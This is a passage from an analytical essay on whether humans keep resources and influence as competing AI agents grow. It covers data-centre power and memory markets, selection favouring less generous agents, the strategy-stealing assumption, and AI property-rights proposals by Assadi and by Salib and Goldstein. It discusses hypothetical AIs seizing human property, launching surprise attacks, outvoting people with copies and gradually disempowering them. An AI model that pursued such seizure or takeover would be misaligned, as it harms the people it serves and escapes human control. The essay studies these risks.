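Growing demand does not always raise prices, either. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, led by Ryan Wiser, found in 2025 that American states where demand had grown faster tended to have smaller increases in retail electricity prices. Higher demand spreads a grid's fixed costs over more sales. This works while there is spare capacity, but PJM is running short of it. Demand there set a record on July 2, 2026, yet that month's auction attracted only 525 megawatts of new generation, about half as much as the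 previous auction, according to Fortune (2026). Higher prices had not yet brought much new supply, as one would expect if total supply is nearly fixed over short periods.

### Memory chips and public resistance

AI also competes with ordinary computers and phones for memory chips. AI processors use high-bandwidth memory, which comes from the same factories as ordinary memory. Micron, one of the three largest makers, said in 2024 that a gigabyte of high-bandwidth memory took about three times as much silicon as a gigabyte of ordinary memory, so each gigabyte made for a data centre displaces about three that could have gone into laptops.

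In December 2025, Micron announced that it would stop selling memory to consumers under its Crucial brand, citing demand from AI data centres. The research firm TrendForce forecast in January 2026 that contract prices for ordinary memory would rise by 55 to 60 percent that quarter. AI demand is one likely cause, but manufacturers had also cut production after an earlier slump, and worried buyers were stocking up. Unlike a shortage of land, a memory shortage can end once manufacturers build more factories, though that takes years.

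People have started to resist being outbid for electricity. In March 2026, Google, Meta, Microsoft and other companies promised at the White House to protect consumers from price rises caused by data centres. Joseph Bowring, the president of Monitoring Analytics, told Utility Dive that the companies couldn't keep this promise under PJM's current rules, and that data centres should either arrange their own power or buy it in a separate auction. Fortune, citing the credit-rating agency Moody's, reports that other American power markets already make large new customers sign contracts that pay for new generation over time.

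PJM has also proposed a rule that would favour households directly. From June 2027, large new customers that hadn't secured their own capacity would be the first to lose power in a shortage, according to *PJM enlists states in plan to hold Big Tech accountable* (Chilsen, 2026). The rule still needed federal approval in August 2026. It resembles Korinek's idea of reserving resources for people, because a data centre couldn't keep its power by offering a higher price during the shortage.

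Other people oppose the data centres themselves. The credit-rating agency Morningstar DBRS reported growing opposition across the United States and the cancellation of some major projects, according to Utility Dive. It also noted that states were considering new taxes, restrictions and moratoriums on data centres. People who can stop a project can keep out a richer bidder, but the company can try to build somewhere else.

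### Agents that spend less on people

An agent that spends money on people has less to invest in its own growth. Suppose two groups of agents start with equal wealth. One group grows by 20 percent a year. The other could grow as fast but spends part of its wealth on people, so it grows by 19 percent.

| Years | Generous agents' share of the agents' wealth |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 50 | 40% |
| 100 | 30% |
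| 200 | 16% |
| 500 | 1.5% |

Nobody attacks the generous agents or takes anything from them. They become less important because the others grow slightly faster.

People wouldn't get poorer while this growth lasted, since even a small part of a fortune that grows by 19 percent a year soon becomes a large income. But a finite resource can't grow like that. If the agents divide a fixed amount of land in proportion to their wealth, and the generous ones leave 1 percent of their land to people, people's share of all the land falls from 0.5 percent at the start to 0.3 percent after a century and 0.015 percent after five centuries.

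The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks argues more broadly in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that natural selection occurs wherever varied individuals pass on their traits and some traits help them spread, even if those individuals aren't alive. AI agents could meet these conditions, because developers produce many versions, base new ones on old ones, and copy the most successful. Hendrycks expects competition among companies and armies to favour agents that gain influence and put their own spread ahead of human interests. A company that dislikes this may still adopt such agents, because it would otherwise lose to a rival that did.

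Beren Millidge considers a population of AIs that mostly start out well disposed towards people. Those that devoted everything to copying themselves or settling new territory in space would spread faster than those that also helped people. The AIs' values could also drift at random as they learned and influenced one another, and Millidge points out that almost any random change would take those values further from what people want.

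An objection is that people do most of the selecting among AI agents today. Customers stop using agents that harm them, just as farmers kept the wheat that fed them best. This selection favours agents that please whoever pays for them, so it protects people for as long as they have most of the money. They might not keep it if AI agents outbid them or became one another's main customers.

Selection also requires differences in generosity among agents, and it can be slow. If agents that gave nothing held only one-thousandth of all agents' wealth, and their wealth grew 20 percent a year while that of the generous agents grew 19 percent, they would need about 825 years to catch up. If generosity reduced growth by five percentage points instead of one, they would need about 160 years. An economy run by AI might grow much faster, which would shorten these times if the gap between the two groups'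 growth rates also widened.

A few ambitious agents can reduce people's share long before they outgrow the other agents. In the earlier model of a shared power grid, nine agents with scruples left people 46 percent of the capacity. If one of the nine loses its scruples, it takes 42 percent, the other eight cut back to 2 percent each, and people keep 42 percent. If a second agent loses its scruples, the two take a third each, the other seven take nothing, and people keep a third.

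People are safer when AI agents seek power only mildly, but agents that seek it more strongly get more of the resource and can use it to make more copies of themselves. This is a serious problem for anyone who relies on agents to be mild.

### Growing first and giving later

A considerate agent could grow as fast as its rivals and help people later, when it has more to give. In the example above, agents that waited a century would have 2.3 times the wealth of agents that gave a little every year, and would still hold half of the total.

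In *The Strategy-Stealing Assumption* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano sets out the idea that whatever strategy misaligned AIs use to gain influence over the future, people with similar resources and aligned AIs could use a similar one. If people and their AIs start with most of the world's resources, they should therefore be able to keep most of the influence and decide later what to do with it. The name comes from a proof that the second player in board games such as Hex can't have a strategy that guarantees a win, because the first player could use it too.

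People can't wait a century for food, but keeping them alive until then might cost very little. Suppose an agent with a wealth of 1,000 spends 10 a year on people. This is 1 percent of its wealth at first, and the percentage shrinks as the agent grows. After a century, the agent has only about 5 percent less than a rival that gave nothing. It holds 49 percent of their combined wealth, instead of the 30 percent it would hold if it had kept giving away 1 percent a year. An agent that always gives away a fixed percentage therefore loses much more ground to its rivals than one that covers a fixed need.

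But the cost may not stay fixed. If people need a certain area of land, leaving it to them costs an agent whatever it could have earned there, and that cost rises as agents bid up the price of land. If the cost rises as fast as the agents' wealth, it takes 1 percent of the agent's wealth every year, and the agent's share falls to 30 percent after all. Being outbid and being outgrown can therefore reinforce each other.

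Christiano treats the assumption as an approximation and discusses several ways it could fail. Aligned AIs may be more expensive to build, for example, so people would start at a disadvantage. Aligned AIs also can't copy some strategies without hurting the people they are supposed to help. An AI that doesn't need clean air can build the cheapest power station it can find, or risk a war that would leave its hardware intact, while one that wants people to survive has to choose something slower or safer.

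People also can't distinguish an agent that plans to give later from one that never will. They would have to trust it for a long time, and its values might change while they waited. If each generous agent had a 1 percent chance per year of abandoning its plan, only about 37 percent would still plan to give after a century.

Finally, the agent has to decide when to start giving. Once it gives away a fixed percentage, it grows more slowly than its rivals and its share starts to shrink. Waiting works if eventually nobody can grow, or the agents can rely on keeping what they have. Otherwise, an agent that wants to keep up with its rivals always has a reason to wait another year.

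## Would law and property rights protect humans among competing AIs?

The best reason to expect competition among AIs to protect people may be that the AIs will need property rights too. Competing agents will want to make contracts and keep what they earn. People already own nearly everything under a system of property rights, and if AI agents join it, they may have to leave human property alone to keep their own safe. Human owners would then need only courts that enforce their claims, rather than the continued generosity of AI agents.

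### Shared law instead of shared values

The economist Robin Hanson made an early version of this argument in *Prefer Law to Values*, a 2009 post on the blog Overcoming Bias. Hanson thinks people should view a future full of far more capable robots the way a retiree views a country to move to. The retiree has few skills to sell there and cares mostly about prices, company and safety from theft, and much less about how the locals answer surveys about their values. If the robots use the same law with people as they use among themselves, people's "retirement income" should buy them a comfortable, though not central, place in that world.

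Retirees are safe partly because the locals expect to grow old too, but robots might not expect to. Hanson also mentions that a democracy with many immigrants might worry that they will vote to overturn the law that lets its people prosper. A law against theft also doesn't stop rents from rising, which can ruin people who own too little.

*How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?* replies that AIs that wanted people to do well would in principle be far better for people than AIs that merely traded with them. That is true, but Hanson's advice is most useful if nobody can be sure of giving AIs such values, because law can restrain agents that want different things.

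### The fear of being next

Guive Assadi, who works at the automation company Mechanize, argues in *The case for AI property rights* (2026) that AIs might respect human property even if people did no work. He compares humans to Alaskans. The other 49 American states could amend the Constitution, strip Alaskans of their rights and divide property worth about $1 trillion, and Alaska could not win a war against them. Assadi thinks they hold back mainly because everyone else would then wonder who was next, and would stop working and investing. AIs that considered seizing human property would have the same reason to hold back.

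Guive Assadi's main evidence is Soviet Russia, where the Bolsheviks seized industry and farm produce between 1918 and 1921. In the podcast episode *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (AXRP), he says that industrial output fell by 80 percent and the grain harvest by 40 percent. Russia was also fighting a civil war, so the seizures can't have caused the whole decline. The Bolsheviks also took farms and factories from people who were running them. Daniel Filan, the interviewer, doubts that the example applies to owners who produce nothing, since seizing their property would not interrupt anyone's work.

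Assadi answers that AIs will become obsolete too. An AI that is useful today may one day have savings but no work, like the humans, so it has reason to oppose a rule that takes property from the useless. The most capable AIs might feel safe, but they may need the labour of weaker ones, which could go on strike or demand higher pay.

Suppose people own 10 percent of all property, and the AIs seize it and divide it in proportion to what each already has. Each AI's holdings would grow by a ninth. If the seizure also exposed each AI to a 10 percent chance of losing everything later, that risk would cancel the gain on average.

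| Human share of all property | Each AI's holdings after the seizure | Risk of losing everything that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 times as large | 90% |
| 50% | 2 times as large | 50% |
| 10% | 11% larger | 10% |
| 1% | 1% larger | 1% |

The risk needed to deter the AIs always equals the human share. This calculation omits losses from fighting and any lost production, both of which would help protect people. Even so, fear protects people best when they own a very small share, so it offers little reassurance to anyone worried about how large that share will be.

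AIs also have less to fear from supporting a small seizure of property than a large one. An AI that supports taking 2 percent of what idle owners have may lose 2 percent of its own property if it becomes idle, a risk much easier to accept than losing everything.

Filan also warns that one theft might set off others. If each AI has an independent 0.5 percent chance of seizing human property, the chance that at least one does so is 39 percent with 100 AIs and 92 percent with 500. After the first seizure, the others have less reason to hold back. Assadi finds this somewhat concerning, but suggests that AIs might police one another because a theft would undermine the whole system, in which case adding agents would also add police.

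### Trade instead of attack

Under today's law, AIs own no property that they could fear losing. A company owns its AI system and may delete it, retrain it or take whatever it earns. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) uses game theory to study what would change if AIs could own property, make contracts and sue for damages.

Their model has two players, humans and AIs, and each can attack the other or leave it alone. An attack means trying to disempower the other side permanently. Legal rights add the option of trading.

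| | Payoffs under today's law | Payoffs with contract and property rights |
|---|---|---|
| Both attack | 1,000 each | 1,000 each |
| Only one attacks | 5,000 for the attacker, 0 for the other | 5,000 for the attacker, 0 for the other |
| Neither attacks | 3,000 each | 3 each per trade, so more than 5,000 each after 1,667 trades |

Under today's law, each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, as in the earlier example of two agents that could cooperate or attack. So both attack and get 1,000 each, although they could have had 3,000 each. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

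Courts can enforce small bargains, such as a vaccine design in exchange for computing time, but not a treaty against attacks, because the loser would have no court left to sue in. Without a court, either side could take what it was promised and give nothing back. Having to pay damages for cheating makes both sides keep their word, and each gains 3 per trade. Once they expect enough trades, peace is worth more to them than a surprise attack.

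Salib and Goldstein argue that a right not to be deleted would be less reliable because it only moves value from humans to AIs. In one version of their model, AIs with such a right get 1,500 by obeying humans who exploit them and 1,000 by attacking, so they obey. But if a successful surprise attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no transfer would prevent conflict. The AIs would need at least 1,000 to obey, leaving humans with 2,999 or less. Humans would then do better by leaving the AIs alone, which would tempt the AIs to attack. Trade avoids this problem because it makes both sides richer.

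Mutual attack remains an equilibrium even with full contract rights, since nobody wants to be the only peaceful side. How much trust peace requires depends on how much trade the two sides expect:

| Trades expected | Value of peace | How likely the other side must be to stay peaceful |
|---|---|---|
| 1,667 | 5,001 | 99.9% |
| 2,000 | 6,000 | 50% |
| 5,000 | 15,000 | 9% |

Salib and Goldstein suggest that granting AIs rights would build some of this trust by showing them that humans intend to trade.

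The AIs must also go on needing people for a long time. Salib and Goldstein write that if players valued later trades less, peace would generally just require more trades. But if each trade is worth 0.1 percent less than the one before, even an endless series adds up to only 3,000, less than the 5,000 from a surprise attack. A 0.1 percent chance after each trade that AIs stop needing people has the same effect. Salib and Goldstein accept that their proposal fails if human labour loses its value. Assadi's version avoids this weakness because AIs protect human owners to keep their own property safe.

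The model also treats all AIs as a single player, so it leaves out rivalry among them. Salib and Goldstein think this simplification may be realistic if the AIs are copies that share the same goals. Rights might then fail to keep the peace, because so many coordinated copies could be strong enough to win a war with few losses.

Peace also doesn't guarantee people a large share. In another of Salib and Goldstein's examples, a war would destroy 20 percent of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning. Each side can therefore expect 40 percent from fighting, so both prefer any peaceful division that gives each of them more than that. If the AIs had a 95 percent chance of winning, they could expect 76 percent and people only 4 percent. Both sides would then prefer peace even if people kept just 5 percent.

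### A rule that protects only AIs

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares doubt that AIs would include people in their legal system. In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that two AIs could respect each other's property without agreeing that most of the Earth belongs to humans. Similarly, human law did not protect the dodo, and someone who sees a farmer take a hen's eggs doesn't refuse to do business with him as a thief.

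Yudkowsky and Soares also expect AIs to build trust by inspecting one another's minds or creating a joint successor, as in the mergers that Dai described. People could not design a trustworthy mind for such a deal, or tell whether a mind the AIs offered would cheat them.

Assadi responds to much of this. He argues that people and AIs can discuss things like wages, as people and ants cannot, and that they would start out under the same law. A man selling ice cream on a beach understands little of how Amazon works, yet Amazon does not seize his cart. AIs may also find it hard to verify one another, since one party could hide a flaw in a jointly built AI. Assadi also asks why AIs would unite against humans when they could form so many other coalitions, including some with humans. He thinks AIs would be most likely to unite against humans if people enslaved them.

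But property law can unjustly exclude a group for a long time. For generations, American law protected white people's property while treating enslaved people as property themselves. White owners had little reason to fear being next, because the law excluded people by race. Similarly, an AI might fear a rule against useless owners, since it could become useless itself, but it would not have that reason to fear a rule against biological owners.

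Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine a city that legally belongs to mice, where people must obey decisions that the mice make by running across a board. They predict that people would end up with nearly all the power. This is a better comparison than the dodo because the mice have legal title to the city.

There is a milder version of this in existing law. When the hotel owner Leona Helmsley died in 2007, she left $12 million in trust for her dog. New York law lets a court reduce a pet's trust if it holds much more than the animal's care requires, and a judge cut this one to $2 million, which was still plenty for the dog to live on. AIs could adopt a similar rule for people and decide how much a person needs.

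Shared law is therefore most likely to protect people when they are hard to single out, when enforcers gain from treating all owners alike, and when people still have influence over changes to the rules. *Seek Peace, Not Values*, another of Hanson's posts, recommends that humans and robots live among each other and use the same institutions to keep the peace, so that many natural alliances include both. Mixed ownership could also help. If people and AIs held shares in the same companies through the same funds, seizing the people's shares could disrupt the AIs' holdings.

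Modern records make owners easy to identify, however. In 2022, Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves after Russia invaded Ukraine. Other central banks then roughly doubled their usual purchases of gold, partly because they feared a similar freeze, but they kept most of their reserves in dollars and euros. Their fear may have been mild because a government could easily avoid a freeze by not invading another country. AIs could avoid seizure just as easily if only human property could be seized.

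### Tasmania and the Cherokees

Assadi worries most about the historical case of Tasmania, which Britain began to colonise in 1803. Rising seas had cut the island off from mainland Australia about 12,000 years earlier, and he says its small population had since lost many technologies, though some of this is disputed. Colonists and Tasmanians killed one another in scattered attacks until few Tasmanians remained. The colonial government moved the survivors to a smaller island, where most died. Some Tasmanian women had families with seal hunters on other islands, and their descendants live in Tasmania today.

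Assadi thinks AIs and people will differ from the British and the Tasmanians, because the gap in ability will start out smaller and both will belong to one property system. He adds that the Tasmanians had no government the British could negotiate with. The historian Henry Reynolds argues that the survivors did negotiate, and agreed to leave in return for promises that the colony then broke. If Reynolds is right, the Tasmanians could make a deal but had nobody to enforce it.

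The Cherokees had adopted American farming methods and a written constitution, and in 1832 the Supreme Court ruled that the state of Georgia had no authority over their land. President Andrew Jackson's administration went ahead with their removal anyway, and the army drove most of them out in 1838. Assadi considers the removal a mistake even from the government's point of view, because other tribes learned not to trust American promises and the wars that followed were worse.

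Assadi says that Thomas Jefferson's earlier plan, by contrast, was probably rational, although he doesn't claim it was just. Jefferson wanted tribes to take up modern farming, which would need perhaps a tenth of their land, and to give up the rest in what Assadi calls a "semi-coerced sale". The fear of being next may therefore prevent the seizure of all of a group's property but still allow the loss of nine-tenths of it.

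Native Americans later lost much of their land without a war. The Dawes Act of 1887 divided many reservations into family plots and let the government sell much of the remaining land to settlers. Native American holdings fell from about 138 million acres in 1887 to about 48 million in 1934, while settlers' titles stayed secure.

Assadi expects AIs to own most property eventually in any case, because they will earn more than people and invest the money. When a reader asked in an online discussion of *AI Rights for Human Safety* whether AIs with property rights would soon own everything, the reply was that it depends partly on whether people keep an advantage in producing some goods. Suppose AIs start with 1 percent of all property, and their holdings grow by 15 percent a year while people's grow by 5 percent. The AIs would own half after about 50 years and 99 percent after a century. People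 would by then have 130 times as much as they started with but could still lose most of the land.

Assadi puts the risk of human extinction or enslavement at 5 to 10 percent if people follow his advice, and perhaps twice that if they don't. These figures don't include futures in which people survive with a small fraction of the world's resources.

### Who enforces the rules

Human property is safer if the enforcers would lose money by seizing it. Suppose AIs run a private court system that charges every owner 0.5 percent of the value of their property a year, and people own 1 percent of all property. If the courts discount future income by 4 percent a year, future fees from people are worth an eighth of what people own, so the courts would gain much more by seizing the property if they kept their other customers. But future fees from AIs are worth about 12 times as much as all human property,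 so the courts would lose money if the seizure drove away more than about 7 percent of their AI customers.

In this example, competition between courts protects humans, provided that AI customers can move to another court and see theft from humans as a threat to themselves. They will stay if they see it as no more threatening to them than a farmer taking eggs from a hen.

Salib and Goldstein point out that AIs with rights would also have something to lose by breaking the law. A fine would do little to deter an AI that expects its owner to delete it, but an AI with property and customers could lose both. They suggest forbidding AIs from investing in weapons or political influence, or from improving their own abilities without human oversight. Penalties would depend on how much closer a violation brought an AI to uncontrollable power, since the violation might not have harmed anyone yet. They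 also advise against giving AIs a right to privacy or a right to copy themselves freely.

All this assumes that someone can make powerful AIs obey. Salib and Goldstein therefore also recommend ways to keep conflict damaging for AIs, such as an emergency system that would cripple the production of advanced chips, which AIs might depend on much more than people do.

### Who changes the rules

Even perfectly enforced rules can shrink what people own. Suppose a family earns $20,000 a year from a farm, and AI companies' bids raise the value of its land to $1 million. A 3 percent land tax would then cost the family $30,000 a year. They would have to sell or rent the land to someone who could use it more profitably, probably an AI company. The family would get a fair price, but humans would no longer be using the land. The tax would treat everyone alike, so no AI would have reason to fear that its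 own property would be taken next.

AIs could change the rules more directly by voting. If AIs could vote and copy themselves, 50 million and one copies of a single AI could outvote 50 million humans. Salib and Goldstein make no firm recommendation about political rights for AIs. AIs without these rights might worry that people would tax away everything they earned. But Salib and Goldstein note that foreign companies and immigrants usually can't vote either, and few governments tax them that heavily, because that would destroy the benefits of dealing with them. People without political power could rely on similar restraint from AIs only if the AIs benefited from dealing with people.

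People could lose influence even if only humans voted. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, governments and cultures have served people partly because they depended on people. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. As AI takes over these roles, institutions have less reason to serve people, even if no AI tries to seize power. The losses can also reinforce one another, since companies that no longer need workers can spend their profits on influencing the law in ways that make it easier to replace more people.

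A government that collects most of its revenue from AI companies would have more to lose by offending them than by offending its citizens. Some governments that rely on oil revenue already pay little attention to what their citizens want. AI companies could also move their computing to another country, so governments might compete to offer them cheap land and low taxes, and that competition would hurt people.

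Retired people show that a group can keep its influence after it stops working. They vote in large numbers, and politicians are often afraid to cut their pensions. But the officials, judges and police who carry out the voters' decisions are people who also expect to retire. If AIs did those jobs, people could still win elections but would depend on AIs to carry out the results.
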